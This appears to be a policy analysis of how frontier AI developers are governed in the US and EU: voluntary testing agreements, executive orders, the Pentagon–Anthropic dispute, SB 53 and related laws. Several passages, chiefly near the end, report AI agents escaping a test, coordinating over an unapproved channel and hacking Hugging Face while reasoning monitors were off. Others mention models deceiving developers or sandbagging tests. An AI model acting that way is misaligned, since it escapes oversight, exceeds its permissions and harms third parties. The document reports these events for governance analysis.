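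More fundamentally, a share price is a poor measure of safety because it reflects the profits that shareholders expect, and harm to other people lowers it only if the company is likely to pay for that harm. Anthropic's filing for the offering described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, Mint reported. The signatories consider this reckless, but to an investor it may be a reason to buy. Someone who believed both the company and its critics could still sensibly buy the shares, because shareholders keep the gains from a risk that everyone shares.

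Investors who wanted more caution could do little except sell, because Anthropic's structure gives ordinary shareholders almost no say in its decisions. Amodei said on the first day of trading that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, but shareholders can't hold the company to that.

Reputation also depends on informed people being willing to criticise. The Center for AI Safety argues that many safety organisations keep quiet about Anthropic because they fear losing funding or jobs. The offering could make this worse, because Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The center led the campaign and has an interest in explaining why more safety groups didn't join, but the conflict it describes would be a problem at any company that funds its critics.

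### What would have to be true

Self-policing could still work, but only under demanding conditions. Developers would have to notice a dangerous model before it harmed anyone, and the people who noticed would need the authority to stop it. If a company loosened its rules, someone able to judge the change would have to find out and have a reason to object. A company that cheated or stayed out would have to lose more than it saved by skipping the safety work. Customers, investors and insurers would need to bear enough of the potential harm to care about it. The scheme would also have to cover every developer able to build a dangerous model, because a single outsider could cause the disaster the members were trying to prevent.

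The companies can't arrange all of this themselves. For instance, they can't make investors bear the cost of a pandemic. But they can choose a common auditor, publish its findings and agree on what happens to a member that fails, all without Congress. The Accord's signatories have already promised to meet regularly, and they could put these steps on the agenda.

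## The case for partnership between government and developers

The US government can read secret files on how nerve agents work and decide whether Nvidia may ship chips to Abu Dhabi, while a private auditor can do neither. Supporters of partnership think the government can use its expertise, and developers' need for its land, licences and money, to get safer models without a general safety law.

Much of the appeal of partnership is that it can be set up quickly and can encourage developers to be candid. An agency can sign an agreement with a developer while Congress is still debating a bill. A developer that volunteers its model also has some reason to help the testers, since it would rather hear about a fault from them than from an attacker. If the law required the testing, the same company might have its lawyers answer each question as narrowly as possible.

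### Testing by agreement

The main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, and it has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

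A developer gives CAISI access to a model before its public release, often in a version with some or all of the safeguards removed. With its safeguards in place, a model will usually refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and the refusal doesn't show what it could explain without them. Testers need to find out because someone may later bypass the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a government weapons scientist can compare the model's answers with facts that the company's own staff may never see.

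The developer decides how to respond to the test results. NIST says the agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements". If testers found that a model could break into the control system of a power grid, they could warn the developer and the rest of the government. A company would probably be reluctant to release the model after such a warning, but the agreements rely on its caution.

### The order of 2 June 2026

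In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Whoever has such a model first can repair the flaws or exploit them. In June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that asks developers to let the government examine such models early.

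The order applies to "covered frontier models", defined solely by whether their hacking ability passes a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at finding software flaws would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements.

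A developer first asks the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners get the model early so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order sets no minimum period for the government's access. Because the period is defined by a release date, it also doesn't obviously apply to a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own research.

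The order bars using any of these provisions as authority for a compulsory licence, preclearance or permit. It sets no penalties and does not specify what happens if testers find something alarming late in the access period. One earlier, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory, Tom's Hardware reported. The draft that Trump rejected in May allowed 90 days of access, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

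Large developers may find it hard to refuse to take part, however. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that participation may be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refused would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny. It might also worry about losing government business. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, described technology companies pitching safety ideas to the administration to keep receiving federal contracts. OpenAI submitted its Astra model for review, and Sam Altman called the process "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

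### The secret framework

The order left the details to a framework, which officials finished by the beginning of August. CBS News reported that they had not published it by 10 September. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say that one took place.

*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the big companies had read the rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer can't easily prepare for a review if only its larger rivals know the terms.

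The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies, including the Treasury and the Commerce Department, over the framework. It sought a court order to disclose the participants' names, the terms they had agreed to and the rules on access to models by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

The White House replied that national security tests may contain classified information, which is a good reason to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold, and a foreign spy could learn which attacks worry the NSA. But the government could still disclose which developers take part, how long they give it access and what follows a bad result. A White House spokesperson offered little reason for withholding these details, saying, "Just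 because things are unclassified, that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

### Land, chips and money

Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill have little recourse if the developer ignores them. An agency that controls something the developer needs can withhold it, and AI megaprojects need a lot from government.

Federal land is the clearest example, because the government once attached safety conditions to its use. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the defence and energy departments to lease sites for frontier AI data centres. Developers on those sites would have had to meet security standards and evaluate the national security risks of the models they built there. A lease can turn these commitments into contractual duties, which the government can enforce as landlord without a new AI regulator. President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and replaced it with one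 to speed up data centre permits. *White House Launches AI Action Plan and Executive Orders* (De Bianchi and Lerman, 2025) covers the new order and two others. The new order also opens federal land to data centres, but it does not require developers to evaluate their models.

Even the Biden conditions would have had limited reach, because a developer that disliked them could build on private land, as SB Energy plans to do in Ohio. To get developers to accept the conditions, the government would have had to offer something that private landowners couldn't match, such as an existing grid connection or a quicker route through environmental review.

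Developers have no such way around export controls. A company needs a US licence to send the most advanced American AI chips to the Gulf, where OpenAI and its partners are building a campus in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If a buyer breaks these conditions, the department can refuse the next shipment. The conditions mainly keep the chips from being diverted to China. The department could also ask how a developer will protect model weights stored abroad, or whether it has tested the models it will run there. But an export licence gives the government no power over a campus in Ohio or Texas.

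The government can also write tests into its contracts and withhold payment from a supplier that fails them. But the sums are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, and the company's valuation has since passed $900 billion.

Public investment could give the government more influence, but the government hasn't always sought it. When it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it agreed not to take a board seat. The Japanese funding for the Ohio campus's gas plants gave the government another chance to ask for safety terms, but the companies have announced none.

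### Testing what it promotes

A government that wants American AI to succeed may not want to hear that a flagship model is dangerous. The administration's AI Action Plan is a strategy to win what it calls the "AI race", according to Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The Commerce Secretary has made CAISI both the industry's "primary point of contact" in government and a tester of its models. It might therefore soften a finding that would delay a release. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until the 1970s, when Congress split the agency after critics complained that promotion had weakened its regulation.

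The conflict predates Trump. In *Statement by Vice President Harris on the Executive Order*, Harris (2025) presented Biden's order on AI infrastructure as a way to maintain America's competitive advantage and protect national security.

Partnership can also reduce the amount of testing. *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* (enikos.gr), citing Politico, reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The institute, one of the best-resourced government testers in the world, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but Anthropic didn't give it Claude Mythos 5.1. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems first, which is a reasonable aim, but a second skilled team might have found faults that the first one missed.

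Supporters can reply that the government has strong reasons to want honest results. Its own agencies use these models, and hostile states could turn the same capabilities against its networks. The NSA, which sets the threshold under the June order, doesn't sell AI. A disaster would also do more damage to the industry than a delayed release. This reply is convincing for cyberattacks and weapons, where the government is a likely victim, but less so when the remedy is a long delay, because the administration most wants to avoid delay. CAISI could answer some of these doubts by publishing more of its findings, so that outsiders could compare them with later incidents.

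### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A government can also use its bargaining power to remove a safety rule, as the U.S. government tried to do with Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The company believed that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

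The Pentagon had worked with Anthropic under these terms, but in autumn 2025 it insisted on a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions and kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin of the California court later pointed out that the first threat implied Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

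Supply-chain laws let the government exclude products that someone might tamper with. Hegseth relied on two such laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company's conduct didn't fit the statute, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The evidence included an email that Under Secretary Emil Michael sent the day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, telling Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

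On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The statute behind it is broader and covers the risk that "any person" might "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's opinions.

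The two courts described the limits differently. Lin found that Anthropic's restrictions on military use existed only in the contract, and that the company couldn't enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The appeals court wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Both descriptions may be partly right, because Anthropic can't alter a model that the Pentagon is already running but does train the next version.

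Both rulings remain in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' defence work, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

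The Pentagon has a serious argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. A commander can't stop mid-operation to argue about terms of service. Voters can replace a president whose military decisions they dislike, but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

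But this is mostly an argument for choosing another supplier. Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to do that, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch. As Lawfare put it, the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". A designation also affects the supplier's dealings with other companies. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, warned that contractors must now agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The National Law Review's account of the ruling suggests that it might extend well beyond AI, to any software company able to cut off a customer for not paying.

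OpenAI's experience offers some reassurance. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If those terms are as firm as they sound, the Pentagon can accept limits much like Anthropic's. OpenAI's limits may have survived because of their wording, or because OpenAI gets on better with the administration, in which case a safety rule would depend on political favour.

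Developers have bargaining power too. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of bans could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, yet it refused to give way, and the government went on discussing how to work with it on Mythos. A smaller company might have had to give in. A very different administration might also later use the appeals court's reading to exclude a developer it thought had too few safeguards, and the one after that might reverse the decision.

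## The case for statutory oversight

The Pentagon worked within Anthropic's limits on military use until Pentagon leaders decided to stop. Supporters of statutory oversight see the same weakness in every voluntary arrangement, since either side can change its mind. A statute binds a company until legislators amend or repeal it, which they have to do in public. It also covers companies that never volunteered, so a law on frontier models would bind Microsoft and Amazon as firmly as the six signatories of the September Accord. And a statute can compel a company to disclose test results it would rather withhold.

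Some developers have reasons to want statutory oversight. A company that admits its model could help an amateur attack a bank risks losing customers to rivals that stay silent about their own models. When Anthropic endorsed California's law in 2025, it said the law would create "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional", according to The Independent's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs landmark bill creating AI safety measures* (2025).

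Congress has passed no such law. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have.

### How SB 53 turns a pledge into a duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

The law applies to anyone who trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations such as multiplications). One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to do that many, while a data centre running 100,000 such chips at full speed would take about twelve days. The law therefore mostly affects companies with access to very large facilities. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

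A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. The law addresses catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's control.

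The companies at the Seoul summit had already promised to publish frameworks. SB 53 adds a legal duty to follow them, though each company, rather than the state, still chooses its own thresholds and safeguards.

The company also has to publish a report with each new model, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role outsiders played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The White House commitments of 2023 did not cover models that a developer never released. However, the public won't see these summaries, because the law exempts them from public records requests.

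A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. A large developer that fails to report, publishes a deficient document, misleads the public about its compliance or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty.

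The Attorney General can act on a violation only after learning of it. Legislators removed a requirement for third-party audits from SB 53 shortly before the bill passed, and Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* predicted that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on someone inside the company reporting it. SB 53 protects employees who do so only if their job involves assessing or managing these risks. An engineer on another team who discovered a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

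### New York and the European Union

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest duties fall on | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | Publish and follow a framework; file disclosures, including on ownership | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, keep it and its infrastructure secure |
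| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
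| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act mostly follows California's law, with additions on incident response and on disclosing who owns a developer, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed a stricter version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90% before the law had applied to anyone. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. Legislators can weaken a statute, just as companies can weaken their voluntary commitments, but legislators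 have to vote on the change.

New York, unlike California, has an agency that can fill in the law's details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the powers of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, to write and enforce rules under the act.

The European Union's AI Act gives its regulator far more power over the model itself. The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests and, as a last resort, order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that don't sign it have the same duties and must show that they meet them in some other way. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

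### The first alleged breach

OpenAI published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, its safety report for a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. In it, the company treated a model as "High" for hacking ability for the first time at a launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safety rules, calls for special safeguards at that level in case the model itself misbehaves, for instance by deceiving its developers or hiding what it can do.

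Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the model without those safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for extended periods. Indirect tests and its own experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that ability.

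Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported the law, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous. OpenAI's treatment of its two uncertainties is also hard to reconcile. It rated the model High for hacking as a precaution because it could not rule the ability out, yet it went ahead without the safeguards when it could not rule out long-range autonomy with certainty either.

The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and ten months later it has announced no penalty under SB 53. It sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face breach, but on grounds of public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

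The Midas Project has since made a complaint that is easier to check. In May OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet the new law's requirements. It commits the company to assigning each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the reports on any of the three major releases since then, most recently GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It had assessed the models under that older framework, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control.

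A court would need expert help to decide whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods, but it could check whether a report assigns a risk tier just by reading it. The risk-tier question would therefore be a better candidate if the Attorney General wanted a simple first case, although OpenAI might argue that it had recorded equivalent assessments elsewhere.

### Thin frameworks

A company that can be sued for breaking its safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. Gallagher, writing on behalf of the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, argues that Anthropic has already done this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept its more detailed safety framework as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher says the compliance document defines levels of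 risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, in which case the law would be enforcing the weaker of the two frameworks.

SB 53 gives voluntary commitments some legal force by forbidding developers to make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever they make them. A company that told the public it was following its voluntary framework while secretly ignoring it could therefore break the law, unless it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith. But the company could simply change the voluntary document, as Anthropic did in February when it dropped its commitment to pause. Even the legally required framework can change at any time, so long as the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

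Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has defended the freedom SB 53 leaves to companies, arguing that the technology is changing too quickly for policymakers to know which safeguards are best. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but denies that companies must therefore write them. In American accounting, a private board of specialists sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees it, so a company can't write the rules for its own audit.

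### Dated rules and inexperienced officials

SB 53's definition of an incident was out of date within about six months. OpenAI's July breach of Hugging Face seems like something legislators would want to know about, but it may not have to be reported under the law. Most kinds of incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and the breach caused none of these as far as anyone has reported. The remaining kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that campaigners want a lower threshold so that companies have to report such hacks.

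The 10^26 threshold may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. New York's rule-writing agency should be able to move faster, and the European Commission can amend its own threshold without reopening the whole act.

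The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, complained that SB 53 makes developers prepare for "hypothetical risks rather than addressing actual, demonstrable harms", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). That objection weakened in the summer of 2026, when escaped agents carried out a cyberattack, though the attack was much smaller than the disasters the law describes.

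Regulators' lack of expertise is a harder problem. California sends reports about rogue AI to an agency that usually handles wildfires and earthquakes, and a lawyer in the Attorney General's office can't easily judge whether a test of a model's autonomy was good enough. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes the office's plan to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Those few people would oversee companies that employ thousands of engineers. SB 53 makes their job easier because they have to judge whether a company did what it said it would do, rather than whether its model is safe. But the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute showed that judging the first can quickly require judging the second.

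### California's proposals of November 2026

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down. On 18 November 2026 he published recommendations that include both. He had ordered them in September, after the summer's hackings, and four outside experts advised on them.

Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that, under the recommendations, the state would set baseline standards instead of leaving each company to write its own. Independent verification organisations, licensed by the state, would test models throughout training and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that these organisations would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would give California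 access to expertise that its own agencies lack.

An auditor that depends on developers for work may hesitate to fail one. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies. The experts recommended giving the state the power to revoke an auditor's licence and said it should consider assigning auditors itself, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and let the state limit the use of AI to design more AI.

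The boldest proposal would let officials order a company to shut down a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Under SB 53, by contrast, the state can only seek civil penalties in court after a breach. The company could ask a court to suspend the shutdown order but would have to comply in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift it once the danger had passed. A mistaken order could still cut off hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, so the quality of the evidence would be very important.

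None of this is law. Legislators return to Sacramento on 7 December, and Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, will have to decide how much of it to support.

### Washington against the states

A federal statute can override a state one, and SB 53 by its own terms does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Opponents of state AI laws have so far failed to get a federal statute that overrides them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

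The Trump administration then tried other means. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, sought comment on a policy statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules and are therefore void. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers these attempts and reports the argument of Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, that neither the president nor the commission has the power to pre-empt state law.

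Political pressure can stop a law without a court ruling. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill much like SB 53 and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor plans to try again.

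The industry's best argument is for one set of national rules. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association said differing state requirements burden smaller businesses most, and that the real issue is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach". This is a fair complaint about some AI laws, such as those on age checks, but it has less force against SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The main duties in both laws apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and New York's legislators deliberately aligned the RAISE Act with SB 53.

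Congress may settle the matter in 2027. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, would bar states from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the core of SB 53. Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats will control both houses from January, with 56 seats in the Senate, but they would still need a few Republican votes to get past a filibuster, and then Trump's signature.

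### A binding law and the Memphis turbines

Sceptics can fairly question whether a statute helps if officials don't enforce it. Elon Musk's xAI has already provided a test case with the power supply for its data centres in Memphis, Tennessee, where the binding law is the federal Clean Air Act.

xAI ran as many as 35 gas turbines at Colossus 1, its first Memphis data centre. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, said they had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. For its second data centre, Colossus 2, the company put turbines on trailers across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator accepted that these turbines were "mobile" and "temporary" and needed no air permit.

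When the NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, the group counted at least 27 turbines with a capacity of 495 megawatts. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, calling the data centre "a matter of paramount national security". The number of turbines had reached 69 by October, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

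On 19 October, Judge Debra Brown refused to let the government dismiss the NAACP's suit over xAI's turbines, holding that Congress had meant to let individuals sue over air pollution even when federal and state governments chose not to act. On 30 October, she also rejected xAI's attempt to end the case and ruled that turbines on trailers are not exempt as mobile sources, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The court has yet to decide whether to stop the turbines while the case continues. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rejects Government’s Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) expects the main legal points to go to appeal.

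xAI has run a large power plant for over a year without permits that a federal judge thinks it needed. The plant's turbines may be gone by the time a court orders anything. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports that xAI said in August it would replace them with a permitted plant, which could take at least a year. A company can finish training several models while a permit dispute is still in court.

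But the law did not fail completely. The case went ahead, even though a state regulator had excused the company and the federal government had taken its side, because the Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue. SB 53 has no such provision, so the Midas Project can publish complaints about OpenAI but can't take the company to court under SB 53 if the Attorney General decides not to act. An Attorney General who depended on the industry's goodwill, or who had more urgent cases, could leave SB 53 unenforced.

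Competitors and campaigners could use citizen suits to harass a developer, and a judge would have to examine evidence about weapons or software flaws that is too dangerous to publish. Legislators could allow suits only over clear failures, such as a missing report, and let the state handle disputes over whether a safeguard is adequate.

### Do these laws reach the landlords?

The turbines also show that a pollution law can cover companies in a megaproject that an AI safety law does not. The NAACP sued both xAI and the subsidiary that runs the power plant, because the Clean Air Act applies to whoever operates the source of the pollution. SB 53 applies to the company that trains the model, so Oracle, Crusoe, SB Energy and Nvidia have no duties under it for OpenAI's models, however much of the equipment they own or supply. The EU rules also apply to the company that provides the model, and the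 FRONTIER Act would cover developers.

One advantage of SB 53 over siting law is that its definitions don't mention where training takes place, so OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, can't escape them merely by training a model in Ohio.

Developers may also pass some duties on to their partners. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights, and the EU act requires protection for the physical infrastructure as well. A developer that rents its computers can hardly do either without the owner's help, so it has a reason to write security terms into the lease. The owner would then owe the duty to the developer, and a regulator could not enforce it against the owner directly.

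California came close to regulating computing infrastructure. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a very powerful model, and to be able to shut off the computers those customers were using. The November proposals revive the shutdown requirement but would require developers to show that they can carry it out. If a developer refused an order or had lost control of its model, officials might need the company that runs the building to cut the power. No proposal yet requires that company to be ready to do so.

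## Enforcing promises through courts, contracts and company charters

On 16 November 2026, two days before Governor Newsom published his proposals, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under laws that do not mention AI, one of which has been in the state's Civil Code since 1872. No other state had sued over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. The case will test how far courts can hold a frontier developer to its promises without an AI regulator. A promise can also become binding if the company writes it into a charter, a share prospectus or a contract.

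### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. They stole internal credentials and copied some of the company's private code. Around 700 agents took part, out of roughly 1,200 that had been exchanging messages through a channel OpenAI had not approved.

Much of a court's decision would depend on what OpenAI knew beforehand. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers who want OpenAI to keep to its charitable mission, assembled a timeline from company disclosures and press reports. A team at OpenAI noticed the agents' messages in May but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and three days later OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. The monitors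 that read its models' written reasoning were not running on those tests.

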